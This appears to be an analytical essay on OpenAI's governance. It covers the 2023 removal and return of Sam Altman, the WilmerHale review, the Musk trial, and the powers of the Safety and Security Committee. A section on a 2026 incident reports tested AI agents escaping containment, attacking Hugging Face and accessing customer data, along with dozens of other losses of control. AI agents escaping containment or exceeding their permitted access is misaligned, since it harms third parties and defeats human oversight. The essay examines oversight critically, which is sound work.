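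Three of the directors were OpenAI's own executives and presumably knew about ChatGPT, so Toner must have meant the outside directors. That makes the episode look a little worse, because any of the three could have told their colleagues. It still isn't clear that anyone broke a rule. None of the witnesses is reported to have cited one requiring managers to tell the board about launches beforehand, and OpenAI had described ChatGPT as a research preview. Directors can normally ask to see a company's records, but they have to know what to ask for. McCauley said the structure needed the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed, but Toner said she "was used to the board not being informed about things."

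The board was also badly equipped to investigate Altman. When the outside directors wanted evidence about him, they turned to Sutskever, who reported to him. Sutskever described the process in testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever produced a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

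Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had passed on some of her information without checking it, including a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job. Murati had heard the claim from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. An OpenAI lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't checked a similar claim about Brockman with Brockman. "It didn't occur to me," he said, adding that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

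The directors had some advisers, whom lawyers later interviewed, but apparently no permanent staff or counsel who answered to them rather than to Altman. DeepMind's health panel could not dismiss anyone, but it had a budget, which it used to hire a law firm and a security firm. OpenAI's board had far more power than the panel but seems to have been less able to investigate whether it should use that power.

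### The deployment safety board

OpenAI had set up the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft to review potentially risky models before their public release. The two companies had tied its scope to a specific event, the release of a model, which should have left fairly little to argue about. Toner testified that the safety board's procedures became "less slapdash" during her time as an OpenAI director.

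Even so, two releases reportedly bypassed the safety board. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Toner learned that Microsoft had put out a version without the safety board's approval. That November, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version, without a review, and Altman told the directors it didn't need one.

Accounts of the testimony differ in a way that affects who was responsible for an unreviewed launch in India. A report of McCauley's evidence, reposted by SarkariForms, links the launch to GPT-4 Turbo. Local News Matters, whose account is more detailed, treats Microsoft's release of GPT-4 and OpenAI's release of GPT-4 Turbo as separate events, so the repost may have merged them. If the India launch was Microsoft's, it is better evidence that the joint safety board could not control a partner than that Altman misled anyone.

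Murati gave the most damaging evidence about the safety review. In recorded testimony, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Sutskever's memo also covered this subject, naming GPT-4 Turbo and Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. But Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. His memo therefore adds almost no support to Murati's account.

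Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review depends on terms that OpenAI and Microsoft have not published. If the terms covered "new models", people could reasonably disagree about whether that included an improved version of a model the safety board had already seen, just as Axon and its ethics board could disagree about whether drones in schools were a new application. Altman might have had a respectable argument for skipping the review, but that would not excuse inventing a lawyer's opinion to support it, if he did so.

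Schizer said that if the facts were as Musk's lawyers described them, the board's duty did not allow it to accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and falsely told others that none was necessary, even if the model turned out to be safe. The nonprofit's directors were the obvious people to enforce the review because they controlled the company, but in practice they depended on the chief executive to tell them when it applied.

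### Five days in November

On a video call around noon on Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman that he was fired. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he responded by resigning as president. Three senior researchers resigned too. Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $10 billion that year, had almost no warning.

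An internal memo reportedly told employees that "malfeasance" was not the reason for the board's decision, but gave them no other explanation. When Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return, which investors including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital were pressing for. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and other executives wanted a new board. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Two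 other candidates had reportedly turned the job down, and Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic, had refused to discuss a possible merger of the two companies.

Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and was willing to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. On Monday, November 20, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the removal. He later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

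The two sides settled late on Tuesday, and Altman was back in charge on Wednesday, November 22. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a member. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

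Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees probably decided the outcome. Threatening to resign is usually risky, and hard for hundreds of people to coordinate, because each of them has to find another job. Microsoft had jobs for everyone and already supplied much of the computing power their research needed. Investors could not vote the directors out, but hiring away the staff would have left the directors with legal control of OpenAI, its name and its models, and almost nobody to run them.

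### Why the directors acted

Toner has always given more than one reason for removing Altman. At the trial she cited "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also said that two of his senior managers had complained about his management, and she accused him of "manipulation of board processes", according to the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley similarly described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from senior leaders.

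The published accounts of the trial do not support many outsiders' initial suspicion that the board removed Altman in a dispute about a dangerous technology. Reports in the week of the removal had described a project called Q*, an attempt to improve AI's mathematical reasoning, and suggested that staff had warned the directors about it. Shear, who was well placed to ask, said during the crisis that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety.

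The directors complained about the safety information they received. Toner testified that Altman had not given them "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. In 2024 she had also accused him of misinforming the board about the company's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. These complaints are about honesty, but directors also can't judge a model's safety if they can't rely on what they are told about its safety review. McCauley, who expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher, said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

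Murati was more worried about how Altman ran the company. She testified that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", that he was "creating chaos", and that he had undermined her as technology chief and set executives against each other. Her evidence about the Deployment Safety Board fits this complaint, because she presented it as a case of Altman misleading a colleague, not as a warning that the model was dangerous. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after the vote, so she is hard to dismiss as a partisan of either side.

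The evidence for a revolt against OpenAI's commercial direction is weaker. Altman had been trying to raise billions of dollars for an AI chip venture, and reporters described his product announcements that November as the last straw for people who disliked the company's turn towards profit. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and less on research. Zilis said that a proposed energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest, had come "super out of left field". But the two men had disclosed their interest and abstained. Zilis had voted for the $10 billion agreement with Microsoft that year, so at least one director with doubts about Altman's candour was willing to support a major commercial deal.

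Personal conflict may have hastened Altman's removal. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, and Altman told her it concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He discussed Toner's possible removal from the board with Altman and at least once supported it. The bylaws would have let four directors remove Toner, just as they let four remove Altman, so she had a reason to care who acted first. That doesn't make her complaints false, and Zilis, who had already left the board, and Murati, who opposed the removal, also described problems with Altman's candour.

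The best-supported explanation for Altman's removal is that the directors thought he had not been candid with them, partly because they gave that reason on the day and have kept to it since. It is also the hardest explanation for outsiders to assess, because employees could not know what Altman had told the other directors in private, whereas anyone can look at a model and argue about whether it is dangerous.

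### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but no full report.

WilmerHale attributed the removal to "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. It found that the directors had not acted because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or that it was developing them too fast. Nor had they acted over the company's finances or what it had told customers, investors and partners. The directors expected the removal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting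 a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

These findings were better for the old board than the headlines about Altman's vindication suggested. WilmerHale concluded that the November 17 announcement had accurately described the directors' reasons and that dismissing Altman was within their "broad discretion". It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The two conclusions are compatible, because the bylaws did not require the directors to show that they had no choice.

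The summary does not say whether Altman had misled the board, which is the question most people wanted answered. It confirms that the directors sincerely distrusted him but does not decide whether they were right to. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the dispute was "simply a breakdown in trust", which makes it sound as if nobody in particular was responsible.

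The review also came from a board created by the settlement that brought Altman back. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to that settlement, and a harsh finding would have reopened the crisis. This doesn't show that WilmerHale softened its conclusions, and the summary mildly criticises both sides. But the board's position makes the missing report more important, because without it outsiders can't compare WilmerHale's statement that safety was not a cause with the directors' later evidence about the Deployment Safety Board.

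WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account can be reconciled if the finding is read narrowly. The directors apparently did not fire Altman because they thought GPT-4 Turbo was unsafe, but they could still have fired him partly because they believed he had misinformed people about whether anyone needed to check its safety. A lawyer might reasonably call that a matter of trust, while Toner might just as reasonably call it a safety concern.

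The new board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to his board seat. It also adopted corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new committees, and later added a safety and security committee. A new anonymous hotline let employees report problems without going through the chief executive, which might have given Sutskever an alternative to sending a disappearing email. The board added three directors with experience at a large foundation, Sony and the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Campbell testified that she had worried at the time that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

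### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman rejected the former directors' and executives' description of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified on May 12, 2026. When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

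According to Quartz (2026), Altman called the removal an "incredible betrayal" that had taken him completely by surprise, and said the board had given him hardly any justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming. The evidence largely supports his complaint about the lack of justification. WilmerHale found that the directors had not let him address their concerns, and Murati had also asked for better reasons. Sutskever conceded that the process was "rushed" and blamed this on the directors' inexperience "in board matters".

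The directors could reply that warning Altman would have given him time to organise against them. Within hours of losing his job, he put together a campaign to return, so their fear was reasonable. But because they acted in secret, nobody had tested the evidence before the vote. An outside lawyer with a week and the authority to interview Kwon could have established whether Altman had misreported Kwon's advice. The directors would then have had either one documented incident to show to Microsoft and the staff or a good reason to stop.

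On May 18 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late under the statute of limitations. He had sought $150 billion in damages, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The verdict was advisory, and the final decision on liability belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Having found the claims too late, the jury did not have to decide whether they were true, so its finding does not establish whether Altman misled the directors.

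A verdict on the merits might not have helped much either, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had diverted a charity's assets. The judge limited the trial to that question, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Nobody had asked the jury whether the directors were justified in removing Altman, or what they should have been entitled to know. Shortly before the trial ended, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) observed that neither side had offered a reassuring story about how to govern AI.

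### Risk or leadership

OpenAI's directors were its highest authority, responsible for both the safety of its models and the choice of its chief executive. The law therefore did not require them to say whether removing Altman was a safety decision or a personnel decision. Unlike Google's council and Axon's ethics board, they did not have to worry about taking on decisions that belonged to management, and nobody seriously argued that they lacked the power to dismiss him.

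The board needed to explain its reasons more clearly once it had to persuade employees who could leave. If it had removed Altman to reduce a risk, employees could ask which one. The directors named no model that they wanted to stop, and dismissing Altman did not withdraw GPT-4 Turbo, which was already on the market. If the board had removed him because of his leadership, employees could compare its judgement with their own experience of Altman, who had led the company to a valuation of about $80 billion. The directors had complaints from senior managers, but Murati wanted Altman to stay and Sutskever soon wanted him back.

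The board's public charge that Altman had not been candid sounded grave enough to suggest a hidden danger or a crime. When neither appeared, the dispute began to look like a personal quarrel. The directors may have had good reasons for saying so little. A fuller explanation would probably have identified Murati, who had supplied the screenshots and was now interim chief executive. Toner has also said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

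Clearer terms could have helped with this part of the problem. If OpenAI's rules had required a safety review of every new version of a model, and had made it a ground for dismissal to mislead the directors about one, the board could have announced a specific breach. Dismissing Altman would then have been a decision about both risk and leadership. Employees could have argued about whether the breach had happened, and some of the 745 who signed the letter might have waited for the facts.

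Microsoft and the other investors might not have waited, however. They had billions of dollars at stake and would probably have considered a breach of procedure over a model that had harmed nobody a poor reason to lose Altman. Employees had money at stake too, because the crisis put in doubt a share sale that Thrive Capital was about to lead, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But money can't explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, and Murati feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

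Sutskever and Toner both voted to remove Altman, but they disagreed about whether the mission required OpenAI to continue to exist. At a meeting after the removal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. Her position had a reasonable legal basis, because the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's purpose, not to the survival of a company it controlled. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that week his answer was "definitely" no.

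## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024–2026

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive but struggled to find out whether a model had gone through its safety review. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which the board set up six months after the crisis, has the narrower job of overseeing how OpenAI develops and releases its models. Unlike any body examined so far, it has powers that two state attorneys general negotiated. Outsiders still can't tell which of OpenAI's decisions need the committee's approval.

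### From recommendations to oversight

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, as it began training its next frontier model. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left the company earlier that month, and that OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team they led, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the new committee with Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. The other five members were senior employees, including the heads of security, alignment science and preparedness. Six of the nine members, including Altman, were employees, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board, which also included Altman.

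This arrangement made some sense for a short review, since the people who ran the safeguards knew them best. But they were assessing their own work alongside their boss, and the committee could only advise.

The committee recommended independent governance for safety, and the board restructured the committee accordingly. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on September 16, named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Taylor was no longer a member, nor were Altman and the other employees.

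Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases and report on how models behaved afterwards. The committee would approve a new framework with "clearly defined success criteria" for launches. The committee and the board had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a new reasoning model.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised version in return for 20 concessions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the committee remained part of the nonprofit.

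The Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues". California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that OpenAI's concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors and the committee's members may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance several interests. If a rival were due to launch in ten days, for example, OpenAI's directors could not count lost sales as a reason to skip a larger safety test. They could still argue for drawing users away from a more dangerous rival, because that argument concerns the public's interest.

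OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

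The mission gives directors limited guidance. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's past filings and quoted the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who thought it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions it. The Delaware Department of Justice read the mission more generously, as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Even on that reading, a director could favour releasing a model early because it might help doctors, or late because it might help hackers. The clause excludes investors' financial interests from the decision but doesn't settle which release date would better serve the mission.

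The restriction on weighing stockholders' financial interests also applies only to safety and security, and the company's directors may weigh those interests as usual on everything else. How OpenAI classifies a decision therefore determines whether directors can consider them, so the meaning of "safety and security" matters more than it would in an advisory body's terms of reference.

**The approval right.** The company and the Foundation must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. According to the California Attorney General's text, this right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI had described that practice in different ways:

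| Date | Who decides on a release | What the committee can do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not specified | Make recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Not specified | Oversee launches "along with the full board", including by delaying a release |
| April 2025 | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | See the process, review decisions and require reports, while the board may reverse a decision |
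| October 2025 | Not specified | Approve actions relating to safety and security, and require safeguards or halt a release |

The difference matters most when the committee hasn't reached a decision, because a true approval right would make the company wait, while the April 2025 policy lets the chief executive go ahead unless the board steps in. The word "effective" doesn't settle which of these the committee has, since it could mean that the right has to work in practice or that the committee has something close to an approval right under another name.

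The clause on halting a release is much clearer. It lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. In the hypothetical case, the committee could insist on the four-week test even if the staff's lower figure of 2% was correct. The clause also avoids one weakness of the 2023 arrangements, because the committee can act without proof that OpenAI broke a rule.

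Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He has the right to attend meetings of the company's board and its committees, and to see their safety and security information. This is an improvement on 2022, when outside directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. But it won't help him find out about an incident that managers keep from the company's board. The committee can also require reports from OpenAI's leaders, provided it knows what to ask about.

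The agreements give the committee a form of outside enforcement that DeepMind's ethics board apparently never had. OpenAI must send California the contract containing the approval right and notify the state before making any material change to the committee's authority. At least one regulator should therefore be able to read the full terms, though the public can't.

### What counts as "safety and security"

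The fullest definition of the committee's powers is probably in a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024, the day before OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment as chair. California's agreement incorporates the powers in that resolution but quotes only one phrase from it.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, noticed the gap immediately. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the approval right as the most important change from OpenAI's first proposal but called the committee's powers "either under-defined or further defined in nonpublic documents". The following September, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor an explanation of what it takes "safety and security" to mean. The contract was also still private, and there is no sign that OpenAI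 has released any of this since.

The public wording of the committee's mandate is partly circular. Safety and security issues include everything committee members do in that role, and the committee's approval right covers company actions relating to safety and security. A matter clearly counts once the committee has taken it up, but the wording includes no test for whether managers had to bring it to the committee.

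Choosing a customer is normally a strategy decision, but OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also affects what the military can do with the company's models. The coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the contract. It also regretted that the mission-only standard did not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may conflict with the public's interest in regulation.

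A model's design could raise the same problem. Not For Private Gain repeated a rumour that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If OpenAI made such a choice, its engineers could reasonably call it product development and the committee a safety decision.

The *Preparedness Framework* is more precise about which models need a safety assessment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents that only staff will use, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, decides unclear cases. Such a rule would have been useful in 2023, when, according to Mira Murati, Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its safety review. However, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it.

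OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be an obvious place to explain the committee's scope. The agreement requires a public report at least once a year, which suggests a first one by about the end of October 2026, but it sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to define "safety and security" and describe how the committee had used its powers. OpenAI had not published one by September, and none seems to have appeared since.

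### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee's power is real is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed a model, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

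The testimony helps clarify "current practice". If a request for more data could hold up a model before the committee's "final review", OpenAI was apparently waiting for the committee to finish. That is more consistent with an approval right than the *Preparedness Framework* is, because the framework gives the final decision to the chief executive. The committee's position may be stronger in practice than OpenAI's published policy suggests.

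It is harder to say whether the committee delayed the models against the company's wishes. A delay usually costs money, so OpenAI probably wanted to release both models on schedule. But managers may also have had doubts about them, which would explain the lack of pushback. Meta had already decided to leave Hun Sen's video up when its Oversight Board ordered the removal. In the quoted testimony, Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, so outsiders can't compare the committee's decisions with what OpenAI wanted.

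Kolter also had some interest in presenting his committee as effective. Still, he was under oath, and OpenAI had little reason to publicize the delays of two products. Without the lawsuit, the public might never have learned of them. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI's oversight, found the testimony encouraging and rated the company compliant with the clause on halting releases.

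### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no customer-facing models or applications. The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's research systems.

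OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the tests. Not For Private Gain compiled a chronology, largely from the company's own disclosures:

- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then repaired.
- On July 7, the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.
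- On July 16, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI had taken about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether managers had told the committee about earlier failures to contain agents. After the incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

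The committee's clearest power, which is over releases, was of little use here because OpenAI was testing the models and had not tried to release them. But the committee's scope also includes "model development", and the July 7 decision to resume testing related to security. Under a broad reading of the approval right, OpenAI needed the committee's agreement to resume, while under a narrow one the committee oversees general procedures and management runs individual tests.

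The narrow reading is defensible, since a few directors can hardly approve every restart of every experiment, and most restarts are harmless. But someone would have to decide which incidents were serious enough for the committee, and OpenAI has not published a rule for this. If managers had no duty to report the June warning, the committee could have fully followed its mandate without learning of it.

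This makes it impossible to say whether the company bypassed the committee. If OpenAI needed the committee's approval to resume the tests and didn't ask for it, the committee failed by the definition used for the other bodies. If the committee knew and agreed, it had enough power but used poor judgement. Publishing the contract and the committee's minutes for June and July would probably settle the question.

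On November 16, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had put growth ahead of safety. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also accused the company of stonewalling its investigation.

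OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The comparison with other companies is partly fair, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it doesn't answer the complaint about disclosure.

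Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A court could rule on both claims without deciding what the committee was supposed to approve. But the Foundation is a defendant, so the lawsuit could still bring out evidence about what its directors knew. The figure of 80 incidents makes that evidence more important, because either the committee received the full list and knew far more than the public did, or its right to information was not working.

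### Who decided the pauses

OpenAI slowed down several times after the incident. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

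In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Management probably made these decisions. OpenAI announced the pauses as company decisions, an executive explained the shelving, and the *Preparedness Framework* gives the final say to the chief executive or a delegate. There is no public account of the committee ordering any of them, or ordering the risk procedures OpenAI published on November 18. Those procedures keep frontier training off the live internet and require reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before its public release.

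But the absence of a public account is weak evidence about this committee, because its two formal requests for delay became known only through a trial. It may have pressed for the pauses privately, or managers may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because they expected the committee to block it. In the second case, the committee's power to halt a release would have worked without being used. OpenAI could easily clear this up by reporting when the committee reviewed each decision and what it recommended.

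The November procedures could also make the committee's job easier, because a required review at each stage gives it specific events to oversee, including when staff begin using a model. This would add to the committee's power if its agreement were needed at those stages, but not if managers conducted the reviews themselves.

The standards for such decisions were already out of date. OpenAI had promised to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached "critical" capability, its highest risk level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities without making the update. The company also appears to have missed its yearly schedule for reviewing and potentially updating the policy, since the text in force was 17 months old. OpenAI said on August 18 that it would revise the framework and add safeguards. That was sensible, but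 the committee had to oversee Astra's development before the rules for it were finished.

Not For Private Gain also criticised OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with AI safety laws. The coalition called it a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI answers some of this criticism in the newer framework, which it presents as a way to meet legal requirements. It plans to keep using the *Preparedness Framework* where its own practices go further. The coalition worries that OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking the weaker policy but can more easily abandon the stronger one.

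Another watchdog, the Midas Project, questioned whether OpenAI was following even its published commitments. The group claimed that the company had not published promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### The Preparedness team

The committee depends on OpenAI's staff to assess severe risks, so a dispute about the Preparedness team affects it directly. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing groups. An OpenAI spokesperson responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

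The disagreement over whether OpenAI disbanded the team or reorganised it is partly about labels. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted that both sides described senior staff taking charge of separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that the research leaders all report to Jain.

Constantin's more substantial concern was that no single team now assessed all of a model's risks together. That could be a problem for part-time directors, who need someone to compare biological, cyber and other risks before a briefing. The Safety Advisory Group may still do this, since the *Preparedness Framework* makes it responsible for reviewing the evidence across subjects. Jain could do it too, but then much of what the committee learns would pass through one executive.

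### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. These nine owe different duties in each role. As directors of the Foundation, they can appoint and remove the company's directors, most of whom are the same nine people. California's agreement requires them to take annual training on these duties, some of it given by the company's chief compliance officer.

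*Not For Private Gain* doubted that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart. Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, listed D'Angelo, an original member of the committee, among those with personal stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A safety delay could affect how much computing power OpenAI needs.

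None of this shows that a director voted for money over safety. OpenAI's agreement with California lets its board decide whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence, and Altman is the only employee on the board. Directors with business experience may also understand the company better. But the mission-only standard requires directors to ignore financial interests that nearly all of them must protect in other decisions.

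The Foundation has money at stake as well. It received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain said this reward could bias the committee towards speed. The effect may be small, since members don't personally receive the shares. Still, even a director who serves only the Foundation knows that a successful launch could pay for its charitable work.

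Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but shareholders can remove up to a third of them in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders can't use this power to dismiss Kolter, who isn't on the company's board. Committee members who serve on both boards could lose their company seats but keep their nonprofit ones.

### Members without staff

Committee members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but still had no chief executive in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* similarly criticised the committee's capacity.

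The agreement requires the company to give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation could demand them. *OpenAI Report Card* slightly overstates the agreement in claiming that it specifically requires proper staffing for the committee, since the clause covers the nonprofit in general.

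During the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. He called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit isn't supposed to conduct that research itself, but checking the company's work also takes staff, or at least a budget like the one DeepMind's health panel had.

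Researchers borrowed from OpenAI's staff would know its systems well but might hesitate to criticise a manager who controls their next promotion. The committee can consult outside experts, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee has its own budget or lawyer. Readers could judge its ability to investigate an incident better from those details than from another general statement of its authority.

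### Paul Christiano's appointment

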